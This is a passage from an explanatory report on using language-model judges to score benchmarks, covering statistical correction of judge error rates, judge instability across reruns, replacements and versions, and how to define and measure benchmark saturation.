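We can check this by working forward from 600 correct answers and 400 wrong ones. The judge would accept 570 of the correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones, or 650 in total.

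The correction has its own margin of error, because 100 labels give only a rough estimate of each error rate. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in one formula, where n is the number of test answers and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the calibration sample:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

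In the example, the three terms in the numerator are 0.000228 for the test answers, 0.000256 for the specificity and 0.000171 for the sensitivity. They add up to 0.000655. Dividing by 0.75² gives 0.00116, whose square root is 0.034. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of ±6.7 points.

The corrected score is therefore 60 ± 6.7 percent, while the raw score is 65 ± 3.0 percent. The raw interval is narrower only because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. If the true accuracy is 60 percent, it falls outside the raw interval of 62 to 68 percent.

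About two thirds of the uncertainty in the corrected score comes from the calibration sample. Having the judge grade 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only to ±5.5, whereas having people label 400 answers of each kind instead of 100 would narrow it to ±4.8.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and make a similar adjustment to the score. This changes the example slightly, to 60.1 ± 6.9. In their simulations, with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, the adjusted intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time at every accuracy they tried. On real human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials. But they were 18 to 27 points wide from end to end, too wide to separate most neighbors on a leaderboard.

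Researchers can also choose how to divide the labels between wrong and correct answers. Lee and colleagues' rule assigns more to wrong answers when the judge's specificity is lower than its sensitivity, and more to correct answers when the reported score is high. For the judge in the example, the rule assigns 104 labels to wrong answers and 96 to correct ones. If the reported score were 90 percent, it would assign about 36 to wrong answers and 164 to correct ones.

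An even split requires extra grading, though, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until people have graded them. When 60 percent of the answers are correct, people must grade about 250 random answers to find 100 wrong ones. Researchers could find them faster by drawing extra answers from those the judge rejected, but this would bring back the problem in the LongDS audit, and they would have to reweight the counts.

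### Where the correction breaks down

The correction is sometimes too small to matter and sometimes larger than the corrected score. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper made the same point, with a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. A reported share of matches of 20 percent stays at 20 percent after correction because the false positives and false negatives cancel. A reported share of 5 percent falls to about 2 percent because most of the apparent matches are false. The paper gives both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see how much the correction changes the results.

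A corrected score can be negative. In the recommender study on films from the MovieLens catalogue, where the estimate of specificity depended on three labels, three of the four corrected percentages fell below zero. With three labels, the estimated specificity can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, and at 67 percent, correction makes any reported score below 33 percent negative. Researchers can cut such values off at zero, but they need more labels to make the estimate more reliable.

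No correction can recover the true score from a judge that always gives the same verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that screened the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one setting it reported no defects, although people had confirmed 23. Since there were no reports to scale up, the formula returned zero or less. Similarly, a benchmark judge that accepts every answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the formula divides zero by zero.

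*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity was the share of defect patterns that the judge caught, but its reported defect rate counted individual turns in a conversation. Putting both into the formula gives an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. A benchmark that scores whole tasks shouldn't use error rates measured on single steps.

### When the share of correct answers shifts

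Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to correct the score. It measures how much higher the judge's average grade is than the human average in the calibration sample, then subtracts that difference from the reported score, without estimating sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose people grade 200 random answers from the system in the example. About 120 are correct, and the judge rejects 6 of them. About 80 are wrong, and the judge accepts 16. The judge therefore counts 10 too many answers as correct, which raises the score on the sample by 5 points. Subtracting 5 from 65 gives 60, the same as before.

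Prediction-powered inference gives a narrower interval, however. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the calibration answers are a random draw from the same pool as the test answers. In this example, the paper's formula for prediction-powered inference gives ±5.4 points, while Rogan-Gladen gives ±6.9 with the same 120 correct and 80 wrong answers. A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge's grades less weight when the judge is less informative. With the best weight, 0.66 here, the interval shrinks to ±4.8.

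This advantage disappears if the calibration sample has a different share of correct answers from the test. In the earlier calibration sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the judge falsely accepted 20 and falsely rejected 5, so its score was too high by 15 answers in 200, or 7.5 points. Subtracting 7.5 from the test score of 65 gives 57.5, which is too low because the calibration sample has a larger share of wrong answers than the test, and therefore more false acceptances. Rogan-Gladen gives 60 in both cases.

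The problem is worse when developers reuse an old calibration sample on a better system. Suppose the sample came from a system that was right 60 percent of the time, and the same judge now grades one that is right 90 percent of the time. The judge's score is 87.5 percent, already too low. Prediction-powered inference lowers it by another 5 points, to 82.5 percent, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct 90 percent.

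Lee and colleagues simulated this with a true accuracy of 50 percent on the test and between 25 and 75 percent in the calibration sample. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, by up to 10 points for a judge with the error rates they used, while Rogan-Gladen was not. The two papers are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice if people label a random sample of the answers being scored, but Rogan-Gladen is safer if the labels come from an earlier system or a deliberately balanced sample.

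### When the error rates shift

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test answers as in the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the judge and its prompt stay the same, but the answers change, and a new system's mistakes may be harder for the judge to catch.

Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.80 in the calibration sample but 0.70 on the new system, whose true accuracy is 60 percent. The judge's raw score is 69 percent, and the correction lowers it only to 65.3 percent. The printed interval does not account for the remaining error of 5.3 points.

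Comparisons between systems depend even more on this assumption. If a developer applies one pair of error rates to every system, the correction widens the gaps between scores but never changes their order, so it can't fix a ranking that the judge got wrong. In the earlier example, System B scored 77.9 percent and System A 74.0, although A was better, because the judge's sensitivity was higher for B. Correcting both with the average sensitivity gives 81.3 for B and 76.6 for A, still in the wrong order. Using separate rates for each system recovers the true accuracies of 78 for B and 80 for A.

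When the error rates depend on something measurable, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the answers into groups, correcting each group's score with its own error rates, and then averaging. This works if somebody has identified the right factor and each group has enough labels. Fifty labels spread over five groups wouldn't be enough.

### When people should grade the answers directly

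In the example, correcting the judge's score with 200 human labels gave an interval of ±6.7 points. If people had instead graded 200 random answers from the system and reported the share that were correct, the interval would have been ±6.8. The judge's 1,000 verdicts barely narrowed the interval, and direct grading requires no assumptions about the judge. If people had to grade 250 random answers to find 100 wrong ones, the share correct among those 250 would have given a narrower interval, ±6.1.

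Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected judge score is more precise than direct human grading, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 percent; otherwise, human grading is always more precise. At 90 percent, the corrected score is more precise if the true accuracy is between about 17 and 83 percent. At 95 percent, the range widens to between about 6 and 94 percent.

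Direct grading is best for very strong and very weak systems. If a system answers 97 percent of questions correctly and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95 percent, 200 direct grades give an interval of ±2.4 points. Using the same 200 grades to calibrate the judge instead gives ±3.4 points, no matter how many answers the judge then grades.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat direct human grading, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. People's preferences between chat responses are hard to predict, so a judge that checks short answers against a reference should do better. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

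This comparison applies only to the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the labelled answers are a random draw from the system's own output, PPI++ can combine the human grades with the judge's verdicts. With the best weight, it is at least as precise in large samples as the human grades alone. In the example it reached ±4.8 with the same 200 labels. The gain depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. Arawjo, whose free software applies these methods, suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its grades and the human grades is at least 0.4, and regards a judge below 0.2 as too poor to use. The judge in the example reaches 0.59, while the lenient judge from the previous section, which accepted 80 of 100 wrong answers, reaches only 0.18. Arawjo's software does not produce any statistics from fewer than 15 human labels.

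The best argument for calibrating a judge is that one sample can serve many systems. Suppose a developer can collect 200 labels and has ten systems to score, each with an accuracy near 60 percent. Dividing the labels evenly gives each system 20 direct grades and an interval of about ±21 points. Using all 200 as one calibration sample gives each system a corrected score with an interval of about ±7 points, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for all ten. With a few dozen fresh labels for each new system, the developer could detect a large change in those rates, but not one of two or three points.

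## What happens when the judge is rerun or replaced

A static benchmark keeps the same questions and reference answers, but its scores also depend on the judge. A judge can grade the same answer differently on a second run. Its provider may retire it, and the benchmark's developers then have to choose another. If they can keep it, it will grade systems that didn't exist when they validated it. A score can therefore change when a system's true accuracy hasn't, and the error rates from an earlier validation study may no longer apply.

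Most research on these problems concerns judges that rate quality or choose between two responses. Comparing a short answer with a reference leaves less room for opinion, so the effects should be smaller there. The few direct tests mostly support this, with one clear exception.

### Running the same judge again

The usual way to make a judge repeatable is to fix its version and set its temperature to zero, so it always chooses the most probable next word. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested how well this works on three chat benchmarks. Four judges each graded the same stored responses from ten systems ten times. On one benchmark, Arena-Hard, the judge compares a system's responses to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model.

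In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged Arena-Hard ten times, and any two runs disagreed on an average of 4.9 percent of the comparisons. The verdict changed at least once on 12.5 percent of the comparisons. These were probably close calls, and two runs disagreed on them about 40 percent of the time. Across judges, the overall disagreement rate ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari didn't establish the cause, but rounding is a likely one. A cloud server processes many requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change how the results are rounded, which may be enough to change the verdict on a close call.

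These changes hardly affected Gemini's ranking of the systems. The top one, top three and top five were the same in every run. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, however, two nearly tied Llama models swapped places in 4 of 10 runs.

The ranking is stable because the random changes average out. Suppose the judge prefers a system's response to a given prompt with probability w. Two runs then disagree with probability 2w(1 − w). The variance of a single verdict is w(1 − w), half the disagreement rate, so a disagreement rate of 4.9 percent means a variance of about 0.025 per verdict. Over 500 prompts, the standard deviation of the win rate from one run to the next is √(0.025/500), or about 0.7 percentage points. The choice of prompts matters more, since it gives a win rate near 50 percent a standard error of about 2.2 points.

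In Ayyagari's breakdown, six of the nine pairs of neighboring models on the Arena-Hard leaderboard were too close to separate with Gemini as the judge, and the same number would have been too close with a perfectly repeatable judge. Across all the judges, rerun noise added at most one such pair.

Reruns matter more when systems are nearly tied. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three systems changed between runs more than half the time. Haiku's verdicts almost never changed, but its top five still differed in at least 36 percent of comparisons between runs because the fifth and sixth systems were almost tied. Such near-ties are common among the best systems on a benchmark close to saturation.

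The true rates may be higher, because Ayyagari didn't stop the provider from returning stored replies to repeated requests. Anand had the same problem. At first, 99.8 percent of the repeated gradings were exact copies of earlier replies, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

A judge that only has to match "four paired tendons" with "4" should change its verdict less often than one that compares two chat responses. Even if it changed its verdict as often as Gemini did, the score on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam would typically move by only about 0.3 points between runs, while the standard error from the choice of questions is about one point. Averaging several runs would remove most of the noise from the judge, but not the errors it makes every time.

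### Choosing a different judge

Replacing the judge can change the results much more than rerunning it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses from nine systems. A user had already voted on each pair. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. They then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the ranking from the human votes.

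The match between rankings was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so if two rankings put d of those pairs in opposite orders, τ is 1 − 2d/36.

| Judge | τ with the human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
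| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim registered the hypothesis that the median τ would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. A developer who switched judges from Haiku to Luna would reverse the order of at least 13 of the 36 pairs, even with the same responses.

More verdicts from Luna wouldn't have resolved its disagreement with human voters. Han and Kim drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts from each judge on 23 pairs of systems where people had a clear preference. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the human preference reliably on 22 of the pairs, while Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size. Luna's disagreement was partly systematic, since it scored Anthropic's systems about 25 percentage points higher than the voters did.

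Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so a different setting might have produced a better match. The study also lost a sixth judge after Han and Kim had seen some results, though they give a logistical reason. More importantly, the human votes record what users liked, which isn't always what was correct. The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than Haiku did, possibly because they give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. The study doesn't test this, so the table can't show which judge is best at grading facts.

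Ayyagari checked 15 orderings expected in advance, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held with every judge. On MT-Bench, the judges' average ratings of the same responses ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 out of 10, so a published rating means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

### Replacing a judge that has the reference answer

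Switching judges usually matters much less when they grade short answers against a reference. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search the web, regraded 3,384 stored answers with three other judges, and none of them changed overall accuracy by more than 0.8 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for instance, accepted 20 answers that the original judge had rejected and rejected 3 that the original judge had accepted, raising accuracy from 21.4 to 21.9 percent.

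Replacing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers being graded stay the same. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells, where the true accuracy was 20.4 percent. With the reference answers, three judges reported 20.1, 25.2 and 32.5 percent, so switching from the first to the last would raise the score by 12 points without any improvement in the answers. Qwen3-14B, which reported 25.2 percent with the reference answers, reported 48.4 percent without them.

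The solar-cell questions are quantitative, and judges may allow different amounts of numerical error, whereas most HyperBrowseComp answers are short and unambiguous. The judges' skill probably matters too, since some that did badly on the solar-cell questions were small models.

A good reference can also make a cheap judge about as accurate as an expensive one. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast decision models on JudgeBench's pairs of correct and wrong responses. With a reference answer, 11 of them scored between 90 and 93 percent, statistically indistinguishable from Anthropic's Opus. The advantage disappeared on tasks with many acceptable answers. On a test of following precise instructions, one of the small models scored 28 percent with a reference and 50 percent with a checklist.

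### The ceiling on a single judge

Suppose a judge likes one system's style and rates its responses 0.2 points higher than equally good responses from other systems. The bonus will still be 0.2 after 30 questions or 30,000. Adding a second judge without this preference would cut the average bonus to 0.1. Anand's variance decomposition puts this in general form. The error in comparing systems has a variance of

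$$\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_r n_j}\right)$$

where nᵢ is the number of questions, nⱼ the number of judges and nᵣ the number of runs. The first term comes from judges' preferences for particular systems. The three terms in brackets arise because some questions suit some systems better than others, because some preferences appear only on certain questions, and because verdicts vary between runs.

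With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, everything in the brackets shrinks to zero, leaving only the first term, σₛⱼ². Comparing it with σₛ², the variance from real differences between systems, gives the reliability ceiling described earlier, σₛ²/(σₛ² + σₛⱼ²).

On MT-Bench, the ceiling of 0.600 for all nine judges means that the judges' individual preferences vary two thirds as much as the systems' real quality does. For the six current judges, whose ceiling is 0.798, they vary about a quarter as much. With unlimited questions, averaging three judges like the nine, or two like the current six, would pass the conventional minimum of 0.8. With only 30 questions, it would take 25 judges like the nine, or 5 like the current six, because adding judges can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

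The instructions to the judge also affect the ceiling. Anand first used a general rating prompt, then switched to MT-Bench's own prompt, with its ten-point scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The ceiling for the same eight judges rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The reference answers probably helped, but the prompt and the scale changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the answers.

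The much higher ceiling for pairwise choices, 0.986, seems to conflict with Han and Kim's results, where judges also compared pairs but disagreed badly about the ranking. The two studies used different judges and systems, which probably explains much of the difference. Anand's pairwise test had only four judges, and its systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, a gap in quality that any competent judge should notice. The ceiling stayed above 0.95 without the oldest models, but this estimate rests on nine systems. Pairwise comparison doesn't reliably make judges interchangeable, and it is also prone to position bias.

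A judge that grades answers as correct or wrong can also be biased toward some systems, if its sensitivity or specificity differs between them. Adding more questions can't remove this bias either. The small changes in HyperBrowseComp suggest that the bias can be minor when the answers are short and the references are good.

### Panels and shared errors

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences, and it need not cost more. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the responses. In its test, five models both answered MT-Bench questions and judged the answers. Three different models came first, depending on which one judged. Qwen 2.5 7B, which the full panel ranked last, tied for first when it judged itself.

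Zhu and colleagues then compared ways of allocating five verdicts per question. When one judge gave all five, the top system differed from the full panel's choice 51 percent of the time. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20 percent. However, the test used the full panel as its standard, so rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

Shared errors also limit majority voting. If judges made their mistakes independently, a majority of nine would be much more accurate than a single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a real panel of nine was 8 to 22 points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors, and carried about as much information as two independent votes. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

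A standard formula shows why. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.4, five judges are worth 1.9 votes and nine are worth 2.1. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5.

Asking the same judge several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 judges, so five votes provide little more information than one. Five votes raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3 to only 48.2 percent.

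In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.78 with the human ranking, below the 0.89 that Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite each reached alone. The three cheaper judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8 percent of the response pairs, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their disagreements were independent. Careless human votes may explain some of this overlap, since each pair had only one vote and three good judges would all disagree with a careless one.

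A second judge is more useful for exposing a bad judge than for confirming a good one. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs of systems and was right on 7 of those. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku shared, 7 of the 8 were right, but the other 15 pairs were left without one. Haiku and Flash-Lite, by contrast, agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong.

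Mixing model families in a panel of judges should help somewhat. Anand found that open-weight judges from different families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. But judges that grade against the same references share any errors in them, so a panel is more likely to help with errors that vary between judges, such as picking out the wrong final answer or missing an equivalent formula.

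### Testing a new version on frozen answers

Developers often have to replace a judge with the next version of the same model, which may not be stricter or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested updates to three open-weight models that rated a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals, and each update had a different effect.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so subtracting a constant from its ratings wouldn't reproduce Gemma 3's. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same rating. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a developer who read only the explanations might not have noticed the failure. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its ratings, and the model had no such problem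 when it rated code.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge before using it for anything important. The old and new versions both rate a small set of stored items, called anchors. Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals, including 12 known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed. The test takes about 200 calls, and developers work through three checks in order.

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
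| Can the new judge still tell items apart? | More than half the ratings are identical, or sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order of the items changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Have the ratings shifted? | More than 10 percent of items cross the selection threshold | Recalibrate, by converting between the old and new scales |

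The order of the checks makes sense, because no conversion can recover a distinction that the new judge doesn't make or undo a change in the order of the items. The cutoffs are less certain, since Zhang and Yang settled on them after seeing much of their data. They later applied the test to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. There, 12.5 percent of the anchor items crossed the threshold, which correctly indicated that the ratings needed recalibration. But the figure was 33 percent on a larger set of proposals, which shows that a small set of anchors can reveal a change without measuring its size accurately. Recalibration reduced the figure for the larger set only to 19 percent.

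Recalibration may suffice less often than the table suggests. On the larger set, all three open-weight updates changed the order of the proposals more than a rerun did, so the second check would require rescoring even for Qwen, whose shift was fairly uniform.

The test would need some changes for a benchmark with reference answers, because a verdict of correct or wrong has no scale to convert. The anchors could be old answers with human labels, which would let developers measure the new judge's sensitivity and specificity directly. Suppose the anchors include 100 wrong answers, and the new judge accepts ten that the old one rejected and rejects none that the old one accepted. That difference would be hard to attribute to chance, but a difference of two answers could easily be noise. Developers would still have to regrade every system's stored answers to make all the scores comparable, which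 means up to 137,500 new verdicts for the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard.

### Keeping an old judge for newer systems

Developers can avoid a change of judge by running an open-weight model themselves, since no provider can retire it. The judge then stays the same while the answers it grades change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects judges trained specifically for grading.

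Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, using three training methods for each. They collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from two groups of models. The older group solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and the newer group solved 42 to 50 percent. Each test item paired a correct answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one regardless of which came first.

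All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger group's answers instead improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained this way remained usable on the weaker group's older answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of the judges trained on those answers.

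Judges seem to be less accurate on unfamiliar answers. Eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger group's answers were slightly less accurate on the weaker group's. Stronger systems' answers might also be harder to grade, but difficulty alone should have made these judges more accurate on the weaker group's answers.

Nearly all the judges also did worse, by as much as 10 points, on questions that weren't in their training data than on new answers to questions that were. Since a static benchmark's questions never change, its developers could train a judge on them. They would have to retrain it periodically on newer systems' answers, and each retrained judge would need its own validation.

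These judges were small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and had no reference answers. A large general-purpose model that hasn't been trained on answers from one generation of models may stay accurate on newer systems' answers for longer, and a reference gives any judge something fixed to check against. But references don't remove the risk. In Chernyshev and colleagues' tests, o1 always had the reference and still graded Llama's solutions more accurately than those of a much stronger Qwen model. A pairwise test also can't show whether a judge that has become less accurate would accept more wrong answers or reject more correct ones, so it can't predict whether newer systems' scores would be too high or too low.

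## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

Researchers call benchmarks saturated in at least three senses, which can give opposite verdicts on the same test.

In the simplest sense, a benchmark is saturated when models score high on it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80 percent accuracy. For robot manipulation, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) requires the best system to have at least a 50 percent chance of success on 90 percent of the tasks. A stricter definition requires scores near 100 percent. These cutoffs are conventions. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out that even the best possible system might never reach 100 percent if some of the test's labels are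 wrong.

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes saturation as the point where the best models match human performance within the margin of error.

In the third sense, a benchmark is saturated when its scores can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on this sense and rejects human performance as the measure of saturation. Human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and systems that have passed the human score may still differ measurably from one another.

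### Three cases

Suppose three benchmarks have 1,000 valid questions each, and people score 60 percent on each benchmark. The table applies each definition to the five best systems.

| Scores of the five best systems | Near 100%? | At or above human level? | Impossible to tell apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 40% | No | No | Yes |
| All at 99% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 66, 72, 78, 84 and 90% | No | Yes | No |

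The three definitions give the same result only for the benchmark on which the systems are tied at 99 percent. The third benchmark is saturated by both the human standard and Deveci and Ataman's 80 percent rule, but it still ranks all five systems, since each is six points from the next and the standard error of those gaps is about two points or less. The best system also has ten points left to gain.

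The tie at 40 percent causes the opposite problem. The benchmark can't rank the five systems, but it would be odd to call it exhausted when they fail most of its questions. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but well below it.

The distinction matters because stagnation can end without any change to the benchmark, whereas systems that all score 99 percent can gain at most one point. In their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as a benchmark where a breakthrough can separate the systems again. In robotics, Yang and colleagues report that the best average score on the randomized tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test for two-armed robots, stayed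 at 46 percent for more than a year. It then rose to 76 percent between August and October 2026.

Systems may tie at 40 percent because they share a weakness, because the grading is too noisy to show a difference, or because the questions are too hard for all of them. On some new robotics benchmarks, most systems score in single digits, which separates them no better than a test they all pass.

### The saturation index step by step

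Akhtar and colleagues express their definition as a number between 0 and 1, where a higher value means the top systems are harder to tell apart. Their example is Math-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

The calculation uses only the highest and fifth-highest scores. On Math-500, the top five were 99.2 percent for OpenAI's o3, 99.0 for Grok-4, 98.3 for DeepSeek R1, and 98.2 for both GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4. The first and fifth scores are one percentage point apart, or five questions out of 500.

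The next step replaces the number of questions, n, with an effective sample size of n^0.5, its square root. For Math-500 this is about 22.4. The standard error of the gap then follows from the usual formula for the standard error of a score, applied to both systems:

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.00794+0.01768}{22.4}} \approx 0.034$$

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives the normalized range, R:

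$$R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta} = \frac{0.010}{0.0338} \approx 0.30$$

The last step converts R into the index:

$$S = e^{-R^2} = e^{-0.087} \approx 0.92$$

If the first and fifth systems have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, the index falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues divide the scale into five labeled ranges. The last column shows the range of R for each label, calculated from the formula.

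| Label | Index | R |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Very high | 0.9 and above | 0.32 or less |

Math-500, at 0.92, therefore has very high saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues use five systems because most of the benchmarks they studied had scores for about five to seven recent, capable models. With fewer systems the index becomes unstable, and with more it includes outdated ones. They wanted a measure that anyone could reproduce from a leaderboard, without needing to know how well people do or the highest achievable score.

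### A tie at any height

The index measures only half of the definition. It does not measure whether scores are near the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. The leading system therefore counts as being at the ceiling whether it scores 99 percent or 40 percent.

If the first and fifth systems on a 500-question test scored 40 and 39 percent, the index would be 0.995. This is higher than for Math-500, even though the gap is also one point, because the standard error is larger for scores in the middle of the scale. Similarly, in the paper's results, LiveBench, a broad benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79 percent. The paper labels its saturation "very high" but explains that this suggests stagnation.

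Readers therefore need to see the top score beside the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) compared the two across several kinds of task. On mathematics benchmarks with a high index, the top scores were all nearly perfect. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of these had a high index.

Majumdar's explanation is that good writing depends partly on taste, which no prompt can fully specify, so even an ideal system would fall short of a perfect score. If that is right, these benchmarks may be saturated at a ceiling below a perfect score. But noisy grading or a weakness common to current systems could produce the same pattern. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation is often hard to tell from stagnation, because good estimates of a benchmark's noise and ceiling are rare.

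Another solution is to publish two measures. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, score a benchmark separately for how well it separates models and how much room it leaves for improvement. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, gets 0.69 for separation but only 0.12 for room. Humanity's Last Exam gets 0.66 and 0.63. But the separation score covers all the models with a reported result, so a benchmark can score high on separation because the weaker models' results differ widely, even if the best models are tied.

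### How much the sample size matters

Taking the square root of the sample size treats 500 questions as if they were about 22. Akhtar and colleagues do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the full sample size would give the largest benchmarks tiny standard errors and artificially low saturation.

Those low values might not be artificial, because a longer test can detect smaller differences if its questions are independent and the grading is sound. A better defence of the adjustment is that the ordinary standard error leaves out a judge's bias and so overstates the precision of very large tests. But this doesn't explain why the square root is the right adjustment.

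With all 500 questions, the standard error for Math-500 falls from 3.4 points to 0.72. R rises to 1.40 and the index drops to 0.14, which moves the benchmark from "very high" to "low" without any change in the scores. The next table repeats the calculation for the paper's five worked examples.

| Benchmark | Questions | R, square root | Index, square root | R, full size | Index, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
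| Math-500 | 500 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | below 0.001 |

All five labels change. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, goes from "high" to "very low".

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices matter across all 60 benchmarks in their study. They changed the number of systems from five to three and replaced the square root of the sample size with either the full sample size or no adjustment for size.

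| Change to the index | Rank correlation with the original | Benchmarks that keep their label |
|---|---|---|
| Three systems instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| No adjustment for test size | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full sample size | 0.92 | 18.3% |

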